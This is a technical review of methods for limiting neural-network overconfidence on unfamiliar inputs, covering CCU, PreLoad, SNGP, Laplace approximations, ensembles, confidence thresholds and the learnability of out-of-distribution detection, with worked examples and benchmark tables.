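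Tang and colleagues' comparison may understate how much training on real outliers helps, because they report an AUROC of only 86.2% for outlier exposure on the same task where Meinke and Hein measured 95.3%. Tang and colleagues' ImageNet results are mixed. Confidence on photographs of plants and animals fell from 35.8% to 31.0%, but confidence on familiar photographs rose from 79.7% to 88.9% even though accuracy dropped to 73.6%. The paper also lists a calibration error of 2.7% for this network, which cannot be right if the confidence and accuracy figures are, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here about 15 points.

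### Explicit densities

A penalty changes the weights of a ReLU network but not its linear growth. Meinke and Hein changed the output formula. Their model, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), estimates one density for familiar images, $q_{\text{in}}(x)$, and another for outliers, $q_{\text{out}}(x)$. With $s_k(x)$ as the ordinary softmax probability and $r(x) = q_{\text{in}}(x)/q_{\text{out}}(x)$, the output is

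$$p_k(x) = \frac{r(x)\,s_k(x) + 1/K}{r(x) + 1}.$$

If $r$ is large, this is almost the softmax probability. As $r$ approaches zero, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$, however extreme the logits are. The ranking of the classes never changes, so the densities affect only the confidence. If the densities are left out of the model and the loss, the method reduces to outlier exposure.

Each density is a mixture of 100 bell-shaped bumps over the pixel values. Training keeps every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Narrow bumps fall off faster than wide ones, so $r$ goes to zero in every direction away from the data. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives a distance from the training examples, computable from the fitted mixtures, beyond which no class can have a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. This distance adjusts for how much familiar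 images vary in each direction, so it differs from plain pixel distance.

For the three-unit network, suppose that $q_{\text{in}}$ has a bump of width 0.1 at each cluster centre and $q_{\text{out}}$ has a single bump of width 3 at the origin. Confidence at the centre (1, −0.5) is then 90.8%, almost unchanged. From 0.42 past that centre outwards along the ray, no class can have a probability above 36.7% (1.1 times one third).

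A related bound covers a whole ball of inputs. Meinke and Hein used it to certify balls around 200 images of uniform noise, inside which the confidence in any class could not exceed 1.1 times $1/K$. They then searched the same balls for images that other methods classified confidently. Outlier exposure, ACET and CCU all used Tiny Images as outliers in this experiment.

| CIFAR-10 network | Test error | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, worst case near noise |
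|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 6.1% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| CCU | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

An AUROC of zero means that the search always found images on which the network was more confident than on any familiar photograph. Outlier exposure had the best result on CIFAR-100 but gave no protection against the search. ACET resisted the search almost perfectly, though it was no better than ordinary training on CIFAR-100.

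CCU needs a large collection of outliers, and it sometimes gives low confidence to images like those it was trained on. Its confidence was below 11%, the level it certifies for noise, on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. On CIFAR-100, test error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

CCU's densities depend on pixels rather than features, so it can separate inputs whose features are identical. In the three-unit example, confidence at (1, −0.9) drops from 90.9% to 39.1%. This matters less with photographs, because a hundred bumps describe the space of images crudely, and a picture of a bus is probably close to at least one of the bumps that cover trucks. CCU did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than outlier exposure, which has no densities, so its improvement on photographs similar to the training data probably came from the outliers.

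### An extra class with squared features

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid fitting densities. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and computes its logit from the squares of the features $z_j$:

$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j v_j\, z_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad v_j > 0.$$

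Far along a ray, the logits of the original classes grow at most in proportion to distance, while the extra class's logit grows with the square of distance. One theorem states that scaling up an input can never drive the probability of an original class to 1. A second states that if a ReLU network's features keep growing along the ray, the extra class eventually gets the highest probability for almost any input.

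Neither theorem gives a distance, but a short calculation gives a ceiling on confidence. If class $k$ has output weights $w_{kj}$ and offset $b_k$, completing the square for each feature shows that its lead over the extra class is at most

$$\sum_j \frac{w_{kj}^2}{4 v_j} + b_k - b.$$

This holds at every input, near or far. With small $v_j$, however, the ceiling can be so close to 100% that it is useless.

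In the three-unit network, setting each $v_j$ to 1 and $b$ to −1 limits the lead to 3.25 and confidence to 96.3%. The table gives the probability of class 1 for this network and for the CCU example above.

| Input | Ordinary | CCU | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5), a training centre | 90.9% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| (1, −0.9) | 90.9% | 39.1% | 87.0% |
| (2, −1) | 99.5% | 33.3% | 94.8% |
| (4, −2) | 99.999% | 33.3% | 4.7% |

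With PreLoad, confidence first rises along the ray, and the extra class overtakes the others only at about 3.3 times the distance of the training centre. PreLoad does not address feature overlap, because the extra logit also depends only on the features.

Rashid and colleagues tested the guarantee on random noise multiplied by 10,000. PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% for all five training datasets. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 100%, and adding an extra class with an ordinary linear logit gave an average of 20% over five runs. On six datasets of images with valid pixel values, the linear extra class averaged 5.7% and PreLoad 6.0%. The squares therefore protect against inputs far from the training data, while PreLoad's performance on images with valid pixel values comes from training on 300,000 outlier images.

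Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, where it dropped from 77.3% to 71.9%, than on CIFAR-10, where it dropped from 94.9% to 93.5%. The CIFAR-100 network also accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold, slightly more than the 79.2% that an ordinary network accepted. Adding PreLoad to an already trained network preserved nearly all of its accuracy, at 76.8%, but the resulting network accepted 88.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

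### Networks that preserve distances

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a different approach, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which is meant to keep the features of unfamiliar inputs from overlapping with those of the training data. SNGP limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances and replaces the output layer with one that measures how close an input's features are to those of the training data.

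Spectral normalisation enforces the limit. After each training step, an algorithm estimates $\hat\lambda$, the largest factor by which a weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), the algorithm replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$ if $\hat\lambda$ exceeds the chosen bound $c$.

Limiting the stretch does not by itself stop two inputs from collapsing together. In the three-unit network, (1, −0.5) and (1, −0.9) have identical features, and they still do if every weight shrinks. The protection comes from residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, then

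$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, different inputs always stay apart, but the distance between them can become very small. After ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.9$, the guaranteed minimum is only a ten-billionth of the original distance.

Current practice does not meet even this condition. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, runs SNGP on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a bound of 6.0 on the stretch. This allows $\alpha$ to exceed 1, in which case the left side of the inequality is negative and the inequality holds trivially. Dimension is another limit, because no continuous function can map 3,072 freely varying pixel values to 512 features without giving some different images the same features, so a network can at best keep apart the images that matter.

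Pixel distance is a poor guide to which images are far from the training data. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that distances between raw inputs may not be meaningful and that the network needs some freedom to transform them. For example, a classifier has to ignore where a truck is in the frame, even though moving it changes many pixels, and notice details that change only a few.

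The new output layer passes the features through fixed random cosines, 1,024 of them in *probly*, and computes the logits from the resulting vector $\phi(x)$. According to *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), each logit also gets a variance,

$$\phi(x)^\top (\Psi^\top \Psi + I)^{-1} \phi(x),$$

where the rows of $\Psi$ are the cosine vectors of the training examples. The variance is small where training examples had similar features and larger elsewhere, and a larger variance flattens the class probabilities. Since cosines never leave the range from −1 to 1, the logits stay bounded and scaling up an input cannot drive confidence to 100%. But cosines also repeat along a ray, so with a finite number of them confidence need not settle at $1/K$. The variance also depends only on the features, so this layer cannot undo any overlap that the hidden layers leave.

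Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for both changes with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. Spectral normalisation alone left confidence high far from the data, and the new output layer alone left it high near a cluster of OOD points. Using both lowered confidence away from the crescents. In the 2020 paper, they found that SNGP was competitive with an ensemble of networks at detecting OOD images and out-of-scope requests to a text assistant, and that it ran in the time of a single network.

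*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but describes SNGP's features as only approximately distance-preserving. It also notes that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty seen when separately trained networks fit the same data in different ways.

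## What Bayesian layers and ensembles change

Several networks can fit the same training data equally well and still give different predictions elsewhere. The original three-unit network and its enlarged version give the same predictions on every training example, but at (2, 2) the original splits its probability evenly between classes 1 and 2, while the enlarged one puts almost all of it on class 3. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 25%, 25% and 50%, which lowers the confidence to 50%. At the training centres, the averaged confidence is still 90.9%.

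A Bayesian network averages over a whole distribution of weight settings in this way. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each setting $\theta$ is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that $\theta$ gives to the training labels. Rescaled so that it adds up to one, the result is the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, where $D$ is the training data. The prediction for an input $x$ is

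$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds only the most probable setting of the weights. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, so practical methods approximate it. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. It needs no prior, but many researchers treat it as a rough approximation of that integral.

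### Why confidence levels off below 100%

A two-class network needs only one logit $f$. The first class has probability $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, and confidence is $\sigma(|f|)$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyzed how such a network behaves far from the data when its weights follow a Gaussian distribution.

In the simplest version only the output weights vary, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $Q$. For an input with features $z$, the logit then has mean $m \cdot z$ and variance $z^\top Q z$. A standard approximation, which replaces the sigmoid with the similar curve of the normal distribution, gives the averaged probability as

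$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m \cdot z}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, z^\top Q z}}\right).$$

Now scale the input by $\alpha$. Once $\alpha x$ has entered its last linear region, its features are $\alpha u + c$ for some fixed vectors $u$ and $c$. The numerator grows in proportion to $\alpha$, as it does in the scaling theorem, but so does the square root below it. The factor $\alpha$ cancels, and the size of the fraction tends to

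$$\frac{|m \cdot u|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, u^\top Q u}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert m \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that $Q$ gives to any direction. Confidence therefore tends to a limit below 100%. A second theorem gives a similar bound when all the weights vary, using a linear approximation of how the logit depends on them. The averaging never changes the sign of the logit, so under this approximation the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

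A network with a single feature and a mean weight of 3 shows how little the bound can mean.

| Feature value | One fixed weight | Variance 1 | Variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| Far limit | 100% | 99.2% | 83.1% |

With variance 1, the limit is 99.2%, so confidence below 1 need not mean that the network is unsure. Variance 9 lowers the limit to 83.1%, but it also lowers confidence at a feature value of 1 from 95.3% to 80.4%. If the training examples lie near 1, the network is still more confident far away than on familiar inputs, so any confidence threshold that accepts the familiar inputs also accepts the far ones.

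Far from the training data, almost every value of the weight makes the network nearly certain of one class or the other, so the average prediction approaches the share of the weight distribution that favours each class. A weight with mean 3 is positive with probability 99.87% if its variance is 1 and 84.1% if its variance is 9. The limits in the table approximate these two figures.

A network with many features can do better because its weight distribution can be narrow in the directions the training features use and wide in the others. This lowers the network's confidence much more on an unfamiliar input whose features point in a new direction than on a familiar input.

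### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation constructs a weight distribution of this kind around a finished network. It takes the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and treats the logarithm of the posterior near that peak as an upside-down parabola, which makes the posterior a Gaussian. Its covariance is

$$Q = \left(H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, summed over the examples, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior. If changing a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. If the loss stays flat, the variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$. The fourth unit's output weight in the enlarged network is an example of the flat case, since no training example switches the unit on.

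The last-layer version needs no retraining and little computation. For CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted it in 23 seconds, and predictions on the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Versions covering all layers took 100 seconds or more.

More data of the same kind can make a Bayesian classifier more confident about inputs far from any it has seen. Suppose a one-feature classifier has 22 training examples at a feature value of 1, of which 21 belong to the first class and one to the second. With a very broad prior, the fitted weight is about 3 and its variance about 1, so the classifier's confidence approaches about 99% as inputs move far from the data. With a hundred times as many examples in the same proportions, the weight stays at 3 but its variance falls to about 0.01, and the limit rises to almost exactly 100%.

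A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a variance that balanced these effects by rewarding good predictions on familiar validation images and uncertainty on images of uniform noise, so their method had some exposure to outliers.

### Results on images

The ten-class tests included ordinary OOD images and uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, which puts its values far outside the valid pixel range. The table compares an ordinary network with the same network after a last-layer Laplace approximation.

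| Training and test images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, Laplace | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: familiar | 97.1% | 92.8% | | |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10: scenes | 74.5% | 57.4% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10: scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100.0% |
| Digits: familiar | 99.2% | 98.4% | | |
| Digits: letters | 82.3% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
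| Digits: scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.6% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, the Laplace approximation almost eliminated overconfidence on scaled noise. On images of house numbers, it lowered confidence by 17 points, but AUROC rose by only 0.6 points because the ranking of images by confidence barely changed. With the same approximation, the digit network stayed 99.9% confident on scaled noise, although the paper's text describes all its Bayesian methods as performing well there. A Bayesian method that covered all the layers did work for the digit network, giving 55.6% confidence and an AUROC of 97.3%.

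The scaled noise is also a favourable test because unscaled noise of the same kind helped set the prior variance. The theorems cover only two classes, so the paper also included two-class experiments. For the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to tell apart, confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise multiplied by 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar images.

### Adding infinitely many features

The limit stays above 50% because the logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the standard deviation grow faster. A network with finitely many units has a last bend along any straight line, but the extension allows for the possibility that the true function bends again further out.

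Along one input axis, imagine a ReLU unit $\max(0, x - c)$ at every position $c > 0$, each with an independent random output weight of mean zero. At $x$, a unit that switched on at $c$ contributes variance in proportion to $(x-c)^2$. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

With finitely many units, the variance eventually grows only as $x^2$. The extension adds this cubic variance to the logits of a trained Bayesian network and leaves their means unchanged. The fraction inside the sigmoid then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so confidence tends to 50% for two classes. Under a similar approximation, a theorem shows that for any number of classes $K$, scaling up any nonzero input drives every class probability to $1/K$.

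The theorem does not establish how soon this happens. With a further variance of $0.1x^3$ added to the one-feature example with variance 1, confidence rises from 92.5% at a feature value of 1 to 96.7% at 10, then falls to 80.9% at 100 and 53.8% at 10,000. In the paper's image experiments, confidence declined at small scaling factors.

Near the data, the cubic term is too small to help much with ordinary OOD images. The paper therefore also adds random functions of the hidden layers' activations, because an unfamiliar image may be further from the training data in those activations than in pixels. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD collections.

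| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 69.5% |
| Laplace and extension, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 65.8% |
| Laplace and extension, tuned with noise too | 3.6% | 24.2% | 63.0% |

The extension helped greatly on digits. On CIFAR-10, it helped only when Kristiadi and colleagues also used noise images to set its strength, and doing so made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. The ensemble did worse than a single network on both collections of colour photographs.

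### Four measures that level off

An ensemble offers more than an averaged confidence, because disagreement among its members can serve as a detection score too. Ulmer and Cinà studied four measures of uncertainty. Two are the largest averaged probability and the variance of each class's probability across members, averaged over the classes. The other two use entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the $M$ individual members:

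$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{H}\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr).$$

The mutual information is zero if all members give the same probabilities, even very uncertain ones, and it grows as they disagree. For the two three-unit networks, it is zero at the training centres and 0.69 at (2, 2), almost the maximum for two members.

The theorem applies to any finite set of ReLU networks, whether from an ensemble, a posterior or dropout, which switches units off at random. As one feature grows without limit, each network eventually stays in one linear region with its own matrix $V^{(i)}$. If none of these matrices contains a zero, all four measures converge to fixed values.

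All four measures depend only on the members' class probabilities, which settle as they do for a single network. If each member becomes certain of a class, the ensemble's confidence far from the training data is the share of votes for the most popular class. If ten members all agree, confidence is 100% and the other three measures are zero, as for a very easy familiar input. If they split seven to three, confidence is 70%, and predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0.61.

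Scaling the whole input has a similar effect, though an ensemble helps only where its members happen to disagree. At (4, −2), both three-unit networks choose class 1, and their averaged prediction is 99.999% confident. At (10, −5), the enlarged network has switched to class 3, so the average drops to 50% and stays there however much further the input is scaled.

The theorem's conditions can fail at a decision boundary that runs parallel to the axis of the scaled feature. Moving along such a boundary doesn't change the balance between the classes, and the matrix can contain a zero for that feature. A prediction may then stay near 50% however far the feature is scaled, and a small step across the boundary can still change it. Scaling the feature eventually moves a point away from any boundary that isn't parallel to its axis. In a test on two crescent-shaped classes, 6.3% of the points that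 Ulmer and Cinà plotted for a single network had a matrix with a zero.

Dropout and an ordinary ensemble showed large open areas of constant uncertainty in that test. When uncertainty was measured by mutual information, these areas mostly disappeared for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

### How far the two results agree

The theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues and of Ulmer and Cinà are compatible, since both describe uncertainty that stops changing far from the data, but they differ on how high that uncertainty must be. A full Gaussian always includes some weights that favour the other class, which keeps its confidence below 100%, but a finite sample may include none. With mean 3 and variance 1, only 0.13% of weights are negative, so 100 random draws are all positive about 87% of the time, and the computed confidence then tends to 100% far from the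 data.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, because certainty carries over from familiar regions to unfamiliar ones. Convergence alone doesn't justify that conclusion. A radial basis function network's confidence also converges far from the data, but to $1/K$, which is what a detector needs. An ensemble fails if its members agree too much, and the theorem does not establish how much they will agree. Ulmer and Cinà recognised this and left the link between the fixed level and the diversity of the members to future work.

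### Ensembles and Laplace methods under shift

Recent experiments mostly favour ensembles. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls them the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once their members are calibrated. In *probly*'s ImageNet benchmark, an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks clearly beat a single network at detecting far-OOD images. The ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so even limited diversity helped. The single network remained highly competitive at detecting its likely errors on in-distribution images.

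Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine methods on brain and muscle recordings from sleeping rodents. The networks learned to label wakefulness and two kinds of sleep in ordinary laboratory mice. The five shifted datasets came from mice with other genotypes, from other laboratories and, in one case, from rats. The table shows macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each sleep stage equally, and the AUROC for telling shifted recordings from familiar ones.

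| Network | Method | F1, familiar | F1, shifted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Ordinary | 89.7% | 76.0% | 72% |
| U-Sleep | Last-layer Laplace | 89.7% | 76.0% | 72% |
| U-Sleep | Ensemble of ten | 91.7% | 82.1% | 81% |
| CNN-GRU | Ordinary | 90.5% | 77.1% | 75% |
| CNN-GRU | Last-layer Laplace | 90.5% | 77.1% | 75% |
| CNN-GRU | Ensemble of ten | 91.3% | 79.7% | 81% |

The ensembles improved accuracy more on shifted recordings than on familiar ones, and also gave better probabilities on the shifted recordings. The last-layer Laplace approximation changed nothing at the reported precision. A plausible reason is that training on about 3.6 million labelled four-second windows left little uncertainty about the output weights. Sørensen and colleagues also chose the prior variance for accuracy on familiar data, not for uncertainty on noise.

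Averaging did not consistently help find windows on which two human scorers disagreed. This fits the distinction between lack of knowledge and ambiguity in the data, since adding networks cannot make an ambiguous recording clear. The best AUROC for detecting shifted recordings was 88%, achieved by Spindle, an older system that combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another.

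How well these methods detect unfamiliar inputs also depends on how uncertainty is measured. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs most reliably, although it warns that this may depend on the kind of shift. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a five-member ensemble for intensive-care records separated newborns from the familiar patients with an AUROC of 75.2% using mutual information and 70.1% using the largest probability, both low for such different patients.

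A Bayesian last layer can still help if the features are good. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) fitted one to fixed features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, FPR95 on images of house numbers was 0.8%, compared with 3.2% for an ordinary output layer with temperature scaling.

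No distribution over output weights can separate two inputs with identical features, such as (1, −0.9) and the training centre (1, −0.5). *CLAPS* (2025) tested this limitation in a simulated regression problem. When the features preserved a shift, last-layer uncertainty rose and the prediction intervals widened. Predictions got much worse when shifted inputs had features similar to those of the training data, but uncertainty rose only modestly. Full ensembles may have an advantage here, because separately trained networks may discard different information.

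## What a confidence threshold can and cannot guarantee

The usual safeguard against confident errors is a threshold. A system computes a score for each input, answers if the score is high enough, and otherwise abstains, which may mean passing the case to a person or to another system. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the rule as a classifier $h$ paired with a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$:

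$$(h,g)(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule works only if the score is lower for the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use. In the three-unit network, a confidence threshold of 90% accepts both (4, −2) and (1, −0.9), although they lie outside the training clusters. Whoever sets the threshold $\tau$ also needs data that resemble future inputs, because a threshold that accepts 95% of last year's photographs may accept a different share of next year's. Someone must also be able to handle the rejected cases, and there may be a great many.

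### A million inputs

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1% are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. This FPR95 of 30% is lower than any of the near-OOD figures given earlier for ImageNet.

| Inputs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 familiar | 940,500 | 49,500 |
| 10,000 OOD | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The system accepts 3,000 OOD inputs and rejects 56,500 inputs, of which only about 12% are OOD. At one minute per case, reviewing the rejected inputs would take more than 940 hours. Even with an FPR95 of zero, only 17% of the rejected inputs would be OOD, because the system would still reject 5% of familiar inputs. Accepting 99% of familiar inputs would cut false alarms to 9,900, but it would also let more OOD inputs through, and FPR95 does not measure how many.

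If only one input in a thousand were OOD, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but the OOD share of the rejected inputs would drop to 1.4%.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and unanswerable

Rejecting a familiar input can still prevent an error. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of all familiar inputs and on 97% of those it accepts. It would have misclassified 21,285 of the 49,500 familiar inputs it rejected. If the OOD inputs belong to new classes, any answer to them is wrong, so about half of the 56,500 rejections prevented an error. The classifier still gives wrong answers to 28,215 of the familiar inputs it accepts and to all 3,000 accepted OOD inputs. About 90% of the remaining errors are therefore on familiar inputs, and a perfect OOD detector would not prevent them.

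Rabanser and Papernot study how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, a perfect ranking would let it answer that share without error, and answering a larger share $c$ would give an accuracy of $a/c$. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a language model answered each of 100 tasks by voting among four attempts and got 62 right. A separate confidence model, fitted to signals such as the agreement between attempts, ranked the answers. The top 50 were 94% correct and the top 75 were 70.7% correct, while a perfect ranking would have given 100% and 82.7%. The ranking picked out a reliable half but did little to order the rest, since the next 25 answers included 6 correct ones and the last 25 included 9.

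Rabanser and Papernot attribute such shortfalls to ambiguous labels, a weak classifier, errors in the ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. They found that recalibrating confidence usually helps little, because most methods change the percentages but barely change how the inputs are ranked. If the ranking stays the same, the system answers the same inputs for any given share $c$.

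An unfamiliar question can also be answerable. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on 1,200 values of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ at points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, then queried them at distances from 2.2 to 4. The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, so 56.3% of the queries repeated part of the curve covered in training. These queries lay in two bands, at distances of about 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4. A search over formulas recovered the exact rule from the training data and gave the right values for these queries, to within rounding error.

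An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on those queries, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The disagreement among its members was only about a quarter of the error, so the ensemble was confidently wrong. Disagreement and distance from the training data were both higher on the queries that the rule settles than on the others, so both scores ranked the settled queries in the wrong direction, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69.

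Rocha and colleagues call abstaining on these queries a false abstention. That label is fair for a system that has found the rule, but the ensemble had not found it, and its answers to these queries were no better than its answers elsewhere. A system that relies on the ensemble was therefore right to abstain. The formula search also depended on having the right functions available. When the researchers removed sine from its options, it returned a wrong formula without warning, although the much larger error on the training data would have revealed the problem.

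### The wrong-questions critique

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that adjusting the score cannot solve the underlying problem. Feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are, and logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the label, but neither is the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

Label uncertainty can be high on familiar images and low on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label can fit. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet models, the usual threshold on this kind of score accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

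Feature-based detection has a different weakness. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space of ImageNet networks, the AUROC for detecting OOD images with Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed OOD images to find those directions, and the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

An extra class for "anything else" has a similar limit. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so reliably with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

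Thresholds can still be useful, although these results rule out a general guarantee. A threshold that accepts 60% of OOD images still rejects 40% of them, compared with 5% of familiar ones. Accepting an OOD input is also sometimes the right decision. Li and colleagues report that BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. Many of its answers may have been correct, because SNLI uses the same three labels. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change in style or cope with it. In their tests, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

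Benchmark mistakes are a simpler cause of some very poor detection results. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents to training data that included memos, the supposedly new class. Removing the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%. Balachandran then checked 24 standard benchmark pairs for signs of the same mistake. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of that pair. This mistake therefore probably does not explain the results of Li and colleagues.

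Balachandran's corrected tests support their main argument. A linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The information needed to separate them was present, but the familiar data alone was not enough to identify it.

### When OOD detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect OOD inputs. They considered a set of scenarios, each pairing a familiar distribution with an OOD one. They called detection learnable over the set if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every scenario as its training data grow.

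This is impossible over all scenarios, because in some of them the two distributions overlap. Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ the errors on familiar and OOD inputs, and $R^{\alpha}$ the average of the two weighted by $\alpha$. Learnability requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where inf stands for the lowest error that any available rule $h$ can approach. With a single familiar class, accepting everything makes the familiar error zero and rejecting everything makes the OOD error zero, so the right side is zero. If the distributions overlap, no single rule can do both, and the left side is positive.

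Even if familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, OOD detection is not learnable across all such scenarios for networks of a fixed size when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. A finite training set does not determine whether a new input nearby is familiar or OOD.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. If the familiar and OOD distributions do not overlap, a large enough fully connected ReLU network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the CIFAR-10 format allows $256^{3072}$ different images, a number with about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little assurance for a realistic training set. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest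 error on each familiar distribution and on every OOD distribution paired with it. Nearest-neighbour detection succeeds in the limit if OOD inputs always stay a minimum distance from familiar ones, the input space is closed and bounded, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. The paper leaves near-OOD detection open.

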